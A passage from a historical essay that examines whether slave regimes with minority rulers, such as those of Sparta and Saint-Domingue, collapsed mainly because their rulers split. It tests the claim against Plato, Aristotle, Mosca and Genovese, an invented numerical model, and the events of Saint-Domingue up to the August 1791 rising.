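# Unity among rulers and the survival of minority rule over enslaved majorities

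## The claim that slave regimes fall when their rulers divide

Under minority rule over an enslaved majority, a small free or conquering population lives off the forced labour of a much larger one. The citizens of Sparta, the Spartiates, lived off the helots, the unfree people who farmed their land, and European planters in the Caribbean lived off enslaved Africans. Some of these regimes lasted for centuries. Historians have pointed to troop numbers, geography, foreign wars and the ability of the enslaved to organise to explain how they lasted and why they ended. An older explanation is that a small group can hold down a large one for as long as it acts together, and that such rule has broken down mainly when the rulers turned on one another.

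The French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, gives an idea of the proportions. Robert Stein's *The Free Men of Colour and the Revolution in Saint Domingue, 1789-1792* (1981) sets out population figures for the eve of the revolution from a description of the colony that the colonial writer Médéric Moreau de Saint-Méry published in 1797. There are two versions of these figures because Moreau's round totals for the three provinces do not match the sum of his parish figures.

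| Group | Moreau's provincial totals | Sum of his parish figures | Share of the parish sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whites | 40,000 | 33,653 | 7% |
| Free people of colour | 27,500 | 23,424 | 5% |
| Enslaved | 452,000–462,000 | 425,146 | 88% |

The parish figures give between twelve and thirteen enslaved people for every white person, and the ratio hardly varied between the provinces. All the counts are open to dispute. Stein thinks that most eighteenth-century authors probably inflated the number of whites and undercounted everyone else, the enslaved for tax reasons, so the true ratio may well have been higher. Stewart King, in *The Gens de Couleur*, puts the number of free people of African descent in 1790 at 20,000 to 30,000. These doubts do not change the broad picture, and *Demographics of Saint Domingue*, on the teaching site Liberty, Equality, Fraternity, also puts the enslaved at almost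 nine-tenths of the population.

The ratio of enslaved people to whites was even higher in British Guiana than in Saint-Domingue. It was twenty or thirty to one, according to the American historian Eugene Genovese in *From Rebellion to Revolution* (1979). The puzzle is how so few people kept so many enslaved for so long.

### Who the rulers were

Any answer depends on who counts as "the few". The ruling group here means everyone who shares in the rule and its benefits and can be expected to help defend it, not only the richest or most powerful. In Saint-Domingue the wealthy sugar planters, the *grands blancs*, were only part of this group. By 1789 nearly half of the whites were *petits blancs*, "small whites", who worked as artisans, shopkeepers and day-labourers in the towns or as overseers on other people's plantations. Most of them owned little, but they were free and fully intended to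 maintain the division between free and enslaved people.

The free people of colour are a harder case, because they helped to defend slavery and some lived off it, but whites denied all of them political equality. They were of full or partial African descent, and their numbers had grown fast, from about 6,000 in 1771. Some owned plantations and slaves. Julien Raimond, who spoke for them in revolutionary Paris, claimed that they held more than half the land and a third of the enslaved people in the colony, though Stein thinks this is probably an exaggeration. They also hunted runaways. Yet after the Seven Years' War ended in 1763, the authorities barred them from becoming officers, from gathering even in small groups and from entering France without special permission.

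The slaveholders of colour belong to the ruling group if it is defined by rule over the enslaved, but not if it is defined by political rights. Counting all the free people of colour with the whites lowers the ratio of enslaved to free to about seven and a half to one. It also makes a war between whites and free people of colour a conflict among rulers rather than a revolt by outsiders. This wider definition fits the facts of slaveholding better, but it also favours the claim that slave regimes fall when their rulers divide.

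Cohesion is the readiness of the ruling group's members to act together against the ruled, even when they quarrel over other things. A split is a conflict in which parts of the ruling group use, or prepare to use, force or outside allies against each other. Lawsuits, lost elections and arguments over taxes do not count as splits, because a definition that included them would class every ruling group in history as divided.

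### Three claims under one slogan

"Slave regimes fall when their rulers divide" sounds like a single proposition. It covers at least three, and they need different evidence.

The economic idea of a binding constraint helps explain the difference. A binding constraint is the one condition so close to its limit that a small change in it changes the result, while the other conditions have room to spare. If a bakery has flour for a thousand loaves a day, bakers who can shape six hundred, and one oven that can bake two hundred, it sells two hundred loaves, and the oven is the binding constraint. More flour or another baker would not raise output, but a second oven would double it, and a crack in the existing oven might halve it. Flour is still necessary, because no number of ovens can make bread without it. The binding constraint can also change. If the miller starts delivering flour for only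 a hundred and fifty loaves, flour replaces the oven as the binding constraint.

A slave regime also needs weapons, food, men willing to fight, a ruled population that cannot easily unite, and perhaps help from a larger power. It may need cohesion among the rulers too. Someone who says that the rulers' unity was what counted could mean any of the following.

If unity is necessary, rulers who divide always lose control of the people they enslave. One clear case of a regime whose rulers fought each other and still kept their slaves would refute this, though a defender could still argue that divisions make collapse more likely. The claim also needs a time limit, because every regime ends eventually. If slavery continued for fifty years after a civil war among the masters, that war is poor evidence that division is fatal.

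*Unity is sufficient.* This is the claim that united rulers never lose. It would be refuted by a ruling group that stayed united and still lost, whether to a foreign army, a revolt from below or a distant government that abolished slavery without its consent.

The claim that unity failed first is a historical claim about the regimes that collapsed. It means that the rulers' cohesion gave way before anything else did, while they still had soldiers, money and supplies to spare. Dates can refute it by showing that the enslaved already had an army in the field, or that fever had already killed the garrison, before the rulers turned on each other. Evidence that another condition was so close to failing that even a united ruling group would have fallen can also refute it. That evidence is harder to get because it concerns what would have happened if the rulers had stayed united.

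A single case in which the rulers split and the regime then fell is consistent with all three claims and settles none of them. Testing the necessity claim means looking for splits that did not end in collapse, and testing the sufficiency claim means looking at rulers who never split. Only the claim about what failed first can be tested by looking closely at a collapse, and even then the order of events matters more than the fact that the split and the collapse both happened. The claims also overlap. If unity had failed first in every collapse, no united ruling group would ever have fallen, which is the sufficiency claim. A cautious historian would say only that unity "mainly" failed first, and the sufficiency claim does not follow from that.

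### Finding a split without peeking at the outcome

Anyone who looks for a quarrel among rulers before a collapse will find one, and this misleads much of the writing about fallen regimes. In Saint-Domingue the *petits blancs* disliked the planters, merchants and administrators gave their first loyalty to France, and the three provinces had rivalries that Stein describes as sometimes intense. The historian Charles Frostin wrote a whole book on white revolts in the colony during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Slavery survived all these divisions and revolts up to 1789. Had the colony collapsed in 1770, a historian could have blamed one of them and sounded convincing.

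When a regime survives, the same reasoning leads historians to dismiss its rulers' quarrels as superficial and conclude that the rulers were united. "The rulers were divided" then means only that the regime fell, so no evidence could count against the theory.

Investigators can avoid circular reasoning by identifying splits from signs that do not depend on whether the regime fell. Some are fairly easy to recognise, such as armed bodies under rival commanders, two assemblies that each demand obedience and taxes from the same people, leaders who jail or kill one another, or a faction that arms the ruled or asks a foreign power for troops. Investigators have to look for these signs in regimes that survived as well as in those that fell, and decide beforehand who belongs to the ruling group. Otherwise they could explain away inconvenient cases by redrawing the group's boundary afterwards, counting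 rebels as rulers to turn a rebellion into a split, or excluding one side to turn a split into a foreign war.

Even a split reliably dated to before a regime's collapse may be a symptom of that collapse. Rulers who see that their regime is failing have good reason to desert it, strike a private bargain with the enemy or blame their colleagues. It therefore helps to know how the dispute started. A quarrel over religion, an inheritance or a revolution in the mother country has a cause other than the regime's failure, so it is better evidence that division brings regimes down than a quarrel over who was responsible for losing the last battle.

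### From Plato to Genovese

The idea is very old, and its best-known statements, though often paired, differ in strength. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks how the best form of government decays into timocracy, the rule of men who love honour. He answers that all political change begins in divisions of the governing power, and that a united government, "however small, cannot be moved" (545d). This is the sufficiency claim, that unity is enough to prevent change. It leaves open whether a divided government must fall.

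Aristotle is more careful in the *Politics*. In Book V, at about 1306a, he writes that a united oligarchy, the rule of a few rich men, "is not easily destroyed from within", in Benjamin Jowett's translation. His example is Pharsalus, a city in Thessaly whose few rulers governed a large population because they had a good understanding with each other. In William Ellis's translation, Pharsalus is itself a small place, which somewhat weakens the example. Both translations agree that unity makes an oligarchy hard to destroy from within but does not protect it from outside attack. Elsewhere in Book V, Aristotle observes that outside enemies can destroy any government, and he cites the Athenians, who ended oligarchies wherever they conquered, and the Spartans, who did the same to democracies.

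Aristotle also saw that quarrels among rulers and unrest among the ruled tend to occur together. He thought oligarchies were in danger both from quarrels among the oligarchs and from quarrels with the people. At Hestiaea, after the Persian War, one of two brothers refused to account for their father's property. The poorer brother enlisted the popular party, the richer one enlisted the wealthy, and their dispute over the inheritance drew in the whole city. Stories like this are decent evidence for the unity view, because the quarrel began with a private grievance and was not caused by any prior weakness in the regime.

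The "people" in Aristotle's examples were mostly poorer free men, who could plausibly hope to win a share in the government. A change of constitution at Hestiaea or Syracuse left both parties' slaves in slavery. Applying his conclusion to a ruling group that holds most of the population in bondage assumes that the enslaved could exploit a quarrel among their rulers in something like the way poor citizens could. That may be true, but the Greek cases do not establish it.

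At the end of the nineteenth century, the Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca argued that a hundred men who act together will beat a thousand who do not, because the hundred can deal with the thousand one at a time. He added that a small group is easier to organise. Arithmetic supports this, since a hundred people make 4,950 pairs who might distrust each other and a thousand people make 499,500. Mosca's ratio of ten to one falls between the ratios for Saint-Domingue with and without the free people of colour on the rulers' side.

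Mosca calls the minority's power irresistible against each single member of the majority, who stands alone. His hundred win because they are organised and the thousand are not. If the thousand came to an understanding among themselves, the unity of the hundred would not guarantee victory. His argument therefore does not support the view that united rulers always win. On his account, rulers can lose their advantage if they divide or if the majority organises.

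Genovese brought the matter to slavery itself. He was comparing slave revolts across the Americas, and wanted to know why the United States had fewer and smaller ones than the Caribbean and Brazil. He listed eight conditions that made revolt more likely. With the help of the summary that Winthrop Jordan gave in *The New York Review of Books* (1980), they run as follows:

- masters lived away from their estates, and the relation between master and slave was impersonal, with a wide cultural distance between whites and blacks;
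- economic distress and famine occurred;
- slaveholding units were large, with one or two hundred people on an average estate, against twenty or so in the American South;
- the ruling class frequently split;
- blacks heavily outnumbered whites;
- people born in Africa outnumbered "creoles", those born into slavery in the Americas;
- the social structure left room for an autonomous black leadership to emerge;
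- the terrain was suitable.

Division among the rulers is one of eight conditions that Genovese listed "without regard for the presumed importance of one relative to the other". He warned in his preface that no model could do more than improve our sense of the probabilities. Jordan suggested that some historians would add a ninth condition, a relatively high status for people of mixed descent. He also found a place that the list does not explain. On the coast of South Carolina and Georgia, the enslaved outnumbered whites by about nine to one, plantations were large and many owners spent months away, yet the region had one major revolt in nearly two hundred years. The lack of a split among the whites is one possible explanation, but the others should be considered before it is accepted, and an unranked list offers no way to choose between them.

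In the body of the book, Genovese relies on division more than his refusal to rank would suggest. He writes that the slaveholders of Saint-Domingue "invited disaster" when they opened a racial chasm between white and mulatto property owners, and he calls Brazil another major example of the importance of ruling-class divisions. But he uses "ruling class" very broadly. His Brazilian case is Palmares, a large community of runaways that arose in the seventeenth century while two empires, the Dutch and the Portuguese, fought over the north-east of the country. Under the narrower definition of a split, that war counts only if part of one ruling group sided with the foreigner, so some of his best examples belong with the evidence about war.

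Genovese's list does not establish that slave regimes fall when their rulers divide, because it concerns revolts, and most revolts failed. None of the risings he names as the most important in English-speaking North America (New York in 1712, Stono in South Carolina in 1739, Louisiana in 1811 and Virginia in 1831) ended slavery even locally. A division that encourages the enslaved to rise may still leave the masters strong enough to crush them. Showing that division ends regimes, rather than just making revolt more likely, takes a further argument about how it affects the rulers' capacity to fight.

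All these rulers depended on soldiers, overseers and informers who could refuse an order. Automated enforcement would remove the need for most of these people, because machines would carry out surveillance, policing and armed force with few or no human agents whose obedience mattered. The rulers' need to agree with one another might then be the only limit left on their power, or a faction with enough machines of its own might no longer need the others to agree.

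## How a division among rulers gives the ruled an opening

A quarrel among slaveholders endangers their rule only if it reduces the force they can use against the enslaved or increases the force the enslaved can use against them. How much it does either depends partly on what the slaveholders are fighting over.

### What rulers fight over

The most familiar divisions among rulers are quarrels over offices and wealth. Two generals want the same throne, or two heirs the same estate, and each wants to keep the system and head it himself. The enslaved are part of what they are fighting over, so neither side has a reason of its own to free them. After one side wins, the enslaved may notice little change except in who gives the orders.

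Fights over who belongs to the ruling group draw in people at its edge, such as the free people of colour in Saint-Domingue. These people may already have property, weapons and military experience, which makes them dangerous enemies. But they may want only to join the ruling group, without changing anything for the enslaved, and admitting them makes that group larger.

When rulers fight over slavery itself, one side wants to restrict or abolish it. The enslaved then have allies who want them free, not only allies who need them as soldiers. Compromise is also harder, because the rulers are now disputing what they had in common.

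Local rulers can also quarrel with the power that backs them, as colonial planters did with governments in Europe. A distant government may profit from slavery, but its members do not live among the enslaved, and few of them depend on a single colony for their income. They would therefore lose far less than the planters by giving up slavery. Such a quarrel is a split within the ruling group only if the distant government belongs to that group.

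A struggle for office can turn into a struggle over slavery when one contender finds that promising freedom to the enslaved wins him soldiers.

A ruling group can also weaken without any quarrel, by shrinking. Members die in war, emigrate, have few children, or lose the property that qualified them for membership. This differs from a split because the members are not using force against each other. A united group can shrink, and its unity may even speed the decline if the members agree to keep newcomers out. Rulers who have become too few need recruits, hired soldiers or allies, rather than the peace agreement that would mend a split. A historian who counted shrinkage as division would blame disunity for collapses caused by falling numbers.

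### How a split weakens control

The most direct effect is neutralisation, in which the rulers' forces tie each other down. A militia company that has to watch a rival company cannot patrol the plantations at the same time, so fewer militiamen guard the enslaved even though the rulers are as numerous and as well armed as before.

Genovese's main example is Palmares, a community of runaways in north-eastern Brazil that lasted from about 1605 to 1695. It grew strong, he writes, while the Portuguese army "had more important things to do", above all its war with the Dutch. Its people spread their settlements over a wide area, so when an expedition destroyed one centre they could regroup at another. Some neighbouring slaveholders made private terms with them and traded in return for guarantees against raids. In 1678, after heavy losses, the supreme chief accepted a Portuguese offer to recognise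 his people's freedom if they gave up land, returned runaways and helped put down slave revolts. A group of younger men under the war chief rejected the treaty, killed the supreme chief and fought on. A force of frontiersmen from São Paulo, hastily raised northerners and a larger body of Indian troops destroyed Palmares in 1695.

The war can explain only part of the history of Palmares, which began about twenty-five years before the Dutch seized Pernambuco, the captaincy around it, in 1630 and outlived their departure in 1654 by some forty years. The war probably helped Palmares grow, but the dispersal of its settlements must also have mattered a good deal. The rulers' distraction helped its people secure a long-lasting refuge, but it did not end slavery in the region. Palmares welcomed those who joined freely and kept as slaves those its people had to carry off from the plantations.

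News of discord among the rulers changes what the ruled expect of one another. Anyone who rises alone is almost certain to die, so each person's decision depends on what the others seem likely to do. Thomas Wentworth Higginson, a Union colonel in the American Civil War, wrote that the enslaved people of the South had lacked knowledge, money, arms, drill and organisation, and "above all" any mutual confidence. An open quarrel among the masters gives many people the same reason, at the same time, to think that others will act.

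*Democracy, Collective Action and Intra-elite Conflict* (Ghosal and Proto, 2008) models this problem mathematically for people deciding whether to join a political party. Joining takes some money or trouble and brings a benefit only if enough others join. There are therefore two stable outcomes, everybody joining or nobody joining, and the same people with the same grievances could end up in either. In the model, everybody joins if the critical mass, the fraction of people who must join to make it worthwhile, is below one half. A split among slaveholders could lower the critical mass for a revolt, since fewer rebels can beat a thinner guard. That critical mass would start much higher than a party's, though, because a rebel slave risks death rather than some money or trouble.

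Genovese maintains that false reports of dissension among whites set off revolts as readily as true ones, which would mean that discord did more to encourage revolt than tie down troops. On Tortola in 1790, in Barbados in 1816 and in Jamaica in 1831, enslaved people rose because they believed that London had abolished slavery and that their masters, with the help of local officials, were hiding the decree. In Buenos Aires in 1805, slaves stopped work because they thought the government had freed them. Whites noticed the pattern. In 1816 a resident of Kingston, Jamaica, warned the British minister Earl Bathurst that the mere mention of abolition in Parliament had nearly destroyed the colonists.

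This is good evidence that expectations matter, but Genovese gives examples rather than a count, and nobody can say whether false rumours worked "as readily" without knowing how many came to nothing. The rumours were also partly true. No decree of abolition existed, but Parliament was discussing measures that the planters hated. The rebels were right that London and the colonies were quarrelling, but they overestimated how far the quarrel had gone. Many of them died as a result, because the rulers' troops were still free to act and crushed the risings in Barbados and Jamaica.

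Bidding begins when a faction offers the ruled arms, rights or freedom in return for help against its rivals. European empires did this to each other in the Caribbean for centuries. Francis Drake prepared his attacks on Spanish towns by allying with local maroons, communities of runaway slaves. In the 1730s Spain promised freedom to slaves from British South Carolina who crossed into Florida, and the Stono revolt broke out in South Carolina in 1739, while the offer stood. But these empires were appealing to people their rivals had enslaved. A faction within one colony has plantations of its own, and the slaves there will hear of its offer within days. It therefore has good reason to wait until it is desperate, and then to offer freedom only to the men who fight.

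A split can also deprive the rulers of the troops, law or money that a larger power supplies to keep them in place. Some ruling groups were too weak to survive without such support. Genovese judged that the Danes would probably have lost the island of St John to the slave revolt of 1733 if French troops had not come from Martinique. Planters who can count on such help may keep far fewer armed men than they would need alone. If the backer then quarrels with them and withdraws, they are immediately short of men, even though no planter has changed sides. The same thing happens if the backer goes bankrupt or loses a war elsewhere, but then the cause is not a split.

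### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that 10,000 armed rulers control a much larger enslaved population, and that guarding it takes 6,000 of them, leaving 4,000 in reserve. The rulers then split into camps of 6,000 and 4,000, and each fighter in the smaller camp occupies one in the larger. The conflict takes up 8,000 people and leaves 2,000 to guard the enslaved population, only a third of the number needed.

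The smaller camp now promises freedom to 3,000 of the enslaved and arms them, so it outnumbers its rival by 7,000 to 6,000. The larger camp has to respond, and could draw level by arming 1,000 slaves or restore its old lead by arming 3,000.

| Stage | Larger camp of rulers | Smaller camp of rulers | Fighters not tied down by a rival | Former slaves under arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 10,000 (united) | none | 10,000 | 0 |
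| After the split | 6,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Smaller camp arms 3,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Larger camp arms 3,000 | 9,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

If *N* is the number of armed rulers, *R* the number needed as guards and *b* the size of the smaller camp, then before any bidding *N* − 2*b* rulers are not tied down by a rival. The guard falls short when *b* is greater than (*N* − *R*)/2, which here is 2,000, so a breakaway faction of just over a fifth of the rulers is enough. Without a split, the group would have to lose more than 4,000 members to fall short. The number is twice as large because a ruler who joins a rival camp removes both himself and the ruler who has to watch him from the guard, while a death or emigration removes only one person.

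The bidding also makes reconciliation less likely to save the regime. After the first offer, a reunited ruling group could put 6,000 back on guard and send the other 4,000 against 3,000 armed former slaves. After both offers, the same 4,000 would face 6,000 armed former slaves, and a reconciliation that might have saved the regime earlier would come too late. Reconciliation ends the neutralisation, but the rulers cannot easily recover the weapons they have given the enslaved.

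This argument rests on assumptions that may not hold. If 2,000 guards were enough, the original split would leave the rulers exactly as many as they needed. The two camps might agree to leave each other's slave patrols alone, as enemies sometimes do with ambulances. If machines did the guarding, few of the 6,000 would be people who could take sides.

### The argument step by step

The example makes it easier to list what someone must believe in order to conclude that a split will end minority rule:

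1. The rulers need most of their armed strength to hold down the majority.
2. Some of them will use force against the others.
3. The factions will not go on guarding the ruled together while they fight.
4. Enough of the ruled will learn of the fight, trust one another and act before it ends.
5. At least one faction will arm the ruled sooner than lose.
6. Those who receive arms or freedom will not help to keep the rest in slavery.
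7. No outside power will send enough help in time.

The argument depends on all seven premises unless the ruled can win without arms from any faction, in which case the two about bidding are unnecessary. Even if each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, all seven would be true only about one time in five, and most splits would free nobody. The premises are not independent, since a long war makes several of them more likely at once, but the calculation is still a reason not to assume that a split will end the regime.

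Events in Surinam, a Dutch colony, count against the sixth premise. When a rebellion broke out in 1772, most of the planters fled to the capital and the colonial troops were inadequate. The authorities bought about three hundred picked slaves from their owners, freed them and sent them against the rebels. These men, known as the Rangers, held the rebels off until regular troops arrived from Europe. Captain John Stedman, who served in the campaign, thought they fought so hard because they wanted to earn their freedom. They also could not safely change sides, because the rebels, who sometimes spared white prisoners, killed every Ranger they caught, and a defector would have been a traitor to the Dutch as well.

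So rulers can arm some of the enslaved and come out stronger, as Surinam's rulers did while united. The 3,000 armed slaves in the invented example threaten both camps only if they care about those still in bondage, or fear that the winner will enslave them again. A faction that chooses its recruits carefully, pays them well and gives the other slaves cause to hate them may avoid this danger. That is harder with thousands of recruits during a civil war than with three hundred.

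### Whether frightened rulers would split at all

The second premise, that some of the rulers will fight the others, is the weakest. Rulers who live among a hostile majority have a strong reason not to fight each other, and that reason grows stronger the more dangerous the majority looks. Fear of the ruled may hold them together better than affection or shared interest could.

There is some evidence that threats draw rulers together. In the American South, as Jordan noted in The New York Review of Books, slaveholders' sense of common interest grew stronger in slavery's final years, when northern abolitionists attacked their position. Fear could even unite rival empires. French troops saved the Danes on St John, and in 1795 the British in Jamaica could rely on help from Spanish Cuba in their war against the maroons. In peacetime, Genovese writes, the region's slaveholders and their armies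 gladly helped each other to keep the slaves down.

Yet the same empires stirred up each other's slaves as soon as they were at war. They knew this was dangerous, but their rivals seemed more dangerous. A faction that expects its opponents to hang its leaders next week will worry less about a slave revolt next year. Fear of revolt can also fade after decades without a serious one. Each faction may then assume that the guard will keep control whatever the faction does, or that the other side will pay for the guard, so the rulers who feel most secure may be the most likely to fight each other.

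Modern dictatorships provide more cases, though they are a different kind of regime. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik collected data on how dictators who served between 1946 and 2008 lost office. About two thirds lost power by unconstitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those, or roughly half of all the dictators counted. Belonging to a small group that ruled a population with no say did not stop these insiders from turning on their leaders.

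A regime can outlast its dictator. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, distinguished the fall of a dictator from the end of a regime. They defined a regime by the rules that decide which group leaders come from and who influences their choices. After Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's inner circle, took over and the same group went on ruling. Across 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

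Even the 45% may overstate what the ruled gained. Geddes and colleagues count a change of regime when officers from one ethnic group overthrow a junta of officers from another, because the new rulers represent different interests, but the people under them are still subjects. Most of the people under these regimes were also never slaves, and a plotter who doesn't have to fear a slave revolt may find it easier to move against his leader. A coup can also end much sooner than a civil war. If one group of officers arrests another overnight, the army is back at its posts by morning, and nobody has needed to arm the population. These figures support the premise that rulers turn on each other, but they are evidence against the idea that every such fight gives the ruled an opening.

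Rulers may also stay together because they are able to fight one another. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, argue that legislatures and parties help dictatorships survive by making it easier for the dictator and his allies to share power. This works only if the allies can credibly threaten to rebel when he breaks the agreement. A dictator who disarmed them all would have no reason to keep his promises. If that is right, some ruling groups stay united because their members can threaten one another, and the members could use the same weapons in a civil war if the balance between them fails.

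### Sharing power without a fight

Conflict within an elite can also open politics to outsiders peacefully. Economists have built formal models of how this happens. The models are about voting rights, not slavery, but they help show when rulers would offer concessions to the people they rule without being forced to by war.

*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico 2004) begins with a simple case in which half the population can vote and two parties compete by promising either cash to chosen voters or a public good, such as clean water, that benefits everyone. Each citizen has one unit of money. The public good would use everyone's unit but be worth three units to each person. A party can win by promising three units in cash to two thirds of the voters, who are a third of the population, and nothing to the rest. If everybody could vote, the same promise would win only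 a third of the votes, so both parties would offer the public good instead. Every member of the elite, the original voters, would then receive a benefit worth three units. None would be worse off and some would be much better off, so the elite extend the vote without any threat from below.

In Lizzeri and Persico's fuller model, the elite is no longer unanimous, but a majority of it can still favour extending the vote when the public good is valuable enough. They apply this to nineteenth-century Britain, where cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones and local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890. They do not rule out the threat of revolution as a cause, but *Conquered or Granted?*, a statistical history of suffrage extensions around the world, gives it much more weight and finds that extensions to the lower classes were a response to revolutionary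 threats.

In the model, the elite extends the vote only if there is a public good to provide. Lizzeri and Persico prove that if politics only divides a fixed sum, the elite will unanimously oppose any extension, because every newcomer takes a share from those already inside. Slavery is close to that case, since the masters' income comes from the labour they take from the enslaved, and sewers and schools would not make up for losing it.

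Ghosal and Proto's argument depends more directly on conflict. Two elites compete for a fixed surplus, and neither knows which of them will later be the stronger. Under oligarchy the stronger will take everything, and it cannot credibly promise otherwise. But the two can agree in advance to give the masses the vote and make it easier for them to organise. Once organised, the masses will side with whichever elite turns out to be weaker, since the stronger would leave them nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the stronger elite then gets 60% of the surplus, the weaker 30% and the masses 10%. An elite with an even chance of being either can now expect 45% on average instead of 50%, but it no longer risks ending up with nothing. If the elites dislike risk enough, both will accept the bargain as insurance.

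Ghosal and Proto also show when such bargains fail. An elite confident of winning will refuse one, because it has little need of insurance. Ethnic or linguistic ties can bind part of the masses to one elite and prevent an alliance with the other. Timing also matters, because an elite that already knows it is stronger will try to stop the masses from organising. France illustrates how such bargaining can go. A conservative government took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte restored universal male suffrage with his coup the following year, though at first only formally.

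In the model, the masses' share can be arbitrarily small, which is partly why the bargain is attractive. Slaveholders could offer similarly small concessions, such as political rights for free people of colour or freedom for a few hundred soldiers. But general emancipation would deprive them of the surplus itself, so a slaveholding faction that offers it is probably already losing or expects the enslaved to take their freedom anyway.

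## Saint-Domingue, 1789 to 1803: white factions, free people of colour and the enslaved

In August 1793 Léger-Félicité Sonthonax, one of the commissioners France had sent to govern Saint-Domingue, declared the slaves of its North Province free. He was losing a war and needed soldiers. By then the free population had been fighting among itself for three years, and slaves in the North had been in revolt for two. Ten years later the last French army left, and on 1 January 1804 the colony became independent as Haiti.

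The Saint-Domingue revolt is the only slave revolt to have founded a state. It is a fair test of the unity claim because the quarrels among the free began with the revolution in France and owed little to any crisis of slavery in the colony. *The British Occupation of Saint Domingue 1793-98* (Geggus, 1978) describes slave resistance there before the revolution as comparatively slight.

### What the free population fought over

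The crown ruled through a governor, who commanded the troops, and an intendant, who ran the finances. François Barbé-Marbois, the intendant in the late 1780s, took slaves from the planters to build roads, and his contractors sent them back with their health ruined. He also demanded the back taxes that planters and corrupt officials had quietly agreed to leave unpaid. According to Oliver Gliech's *L'insurrection des esclaves de Saint-Domingue et l'effondrement du pouvoir blanc*, Barbé-Marbois then announced that he would publish a list of the debtors, and a revolt drove him out. He left for France in October 1789.

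The large planters wanted an elected colonial government and an end to the French merchants' monopoly over their trade. Stein adds that they were deep in debt to those merchants and saw autonomy as a quick way to escape it. Geggus doubts that debt was such a strong motive. Colonial law barred creditors from seizing slaves and made it almost impossible to seize land, so a planter could ignore his debts without leaving the empire.

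Poorer whites, the *petits blancs*, wanted a say in government and a firm colour line. The Patriots were the party that pushed hardest for self-government. Geggus finds that most Patriot deputies were middling planters hostile to absentee owners, and one early investigator reported that they despised the white poor. Some historians have instead seen the Patriots as the party of the *petits blancs*. The free people of colour wanted political equality within a slave society, and in return they offered to help the planters control the slaves.

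None of these groups wanted to end slavery. Apart from the governor's party, the white factions had much the same aims and differed mainly over how far to defy France. In Gliech's account, they fought because control of the new government was so valuable. Whoever held it would hand out land, water rights and official posts, and collect the taxes. He describes the leading colonists as commanders without troops, who had little following outside their own parishes and overestimated their strength. Only 4% of owners held land in more than one province. So the first split was over office and wealth, and a second soon developed alongside it over who belonged to the ruling group.

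### Two years of conflict before the slaves rose

In the spring of 1790 a General Assembly met at the port of Saint-Marc, declared itself sovereign and drew up a constitution that left France little say over trade. A separate Assembly of the North already had its own troops. In July the Saint-Marc deputies opened the colony's ports to foreign ships, which shocked moderate colonists. By then barely a hundred of the 212 deputies were still attending. In August the governor's soldiers and the Assembly of the North drove them out, and 85 of them fled to France.

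Rival assemblies with rival troops meet the test for a split, and this split came a full year before the slave revolt. It had little immediate effect on the plantations. The confrontation ended too quickly to tie down many men, and no general slave rising followed. The free people of colour had helped the governor's side, but whites gave them nothing in return.

Free people of colour took up arms in October 1790. Vincent Ogé, a coffee merchant of mixed descent who owned half a plantation in the northern parish of Dondon, had been in Paris asking for political equality. He returned, raised a small army in the parish of Grande-Rivière and marched towards Cap Français, the colony's largest town. He won one fight before the whites routed him. He escaped to the Spanish part of the island, but the Spanish handed him back, and the colonial authorities had him broken on the wheel in late February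 or early March 1791 (the histories that Stein consulted give three different dates).

Ogé did not seek the slaves' support. Henry Watt-Walter notes in *From Saint-Domingue to Haiti* that Ogé fully intended to uphold slavery. According to Stein, both sides even said they were fighting to prevent a slave revolution. The whites' victory kept most free people of colour in the northern plain obedient for a time. Gliech thinks it also deprived the whites of an ally they would soon need.

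The division reached the army on 4 March 1791. Colonel Thomas-Antoine Mauduit du Plessis, a royalist, commanded the regiment at Port-au-Prince, the capital, and had helped to put down the Patriots there the previous July. Soldiers newly arrived from France joined his own men in a mutiny and killed him, and radicals took over the town. This was more dangerous than two militias neutralising each other, because the governor could no longer assume that regular troops would obey him.

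Two months later, on 15 May, the National Assembly in Paris gave equal political rights to free people of colour whose parents had both been free. The decree enfranchised only a few hundred people, according to Brown University's *The August 1791 Slave Revolt*. Yet white planters found it intolerable, and Governor Blanchelande refused to apply it. White colonists who had been bitterly divided now agreed in opposing the decree. By late July free people of colour in the West Province, who were almost as numerous there as the whites, were gathering in armed bands. By uniting against the decree, the whites had widened the split within the larger group of people who defended slavery.

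### The rising of August 1791

On the night of 22–23 August, slaves on the sugar plain around Cap Français revolted, killed whites and set fire to the cane. About ten thousand took part, and within three months the number had grown eightfold, according to the London Review of Books. Observers commonly reported that over 200 sugar and 1,000 coffee plantations were ruined. Stein notes that some contemporaries suspected the colonists of exaggerating to scare Paris into dropping the May decree.

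EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, attributes the revolt's rapid spread mainly to "the masters' lack of cohesion". Geggus similarly argues that slaves revolted when they had a prospect of winning, which depended on "the strength and unity of the master class". The slaves of Saint-Domingue had watched their masters attack the government for two years. Geggus also points out that the colony had about as many soldiers as Jamaica, for twice as many slaves and nearly three times the area. This comparison supports the unity claim less than it seems to, because a united Saint-Domingue would have had the same thin garrison.

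There is more direct evidence that quarrels hampered the defence. Several northern parishes refused to coordinate against the insurgents because, a white captive reported, the people of Grande-Rivière were enemies of those of Dondon, who detested those of Marmelade. When fresh troops landed, each faction hoped to win them over. Blanchelande complained that autumn of being "continually harassed on my own side by enemies almost as dangerous" as the insurgents.

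Divisions among the rulers had also been changing what the enslaved thought possible. As early as September 1789 the intendant wrote that slaves were telling each other the "white slaves" in France had killed their masters and now governed themselves. Some insurgents later demanded an extra free day each week, which they apparently believed the king had granted.

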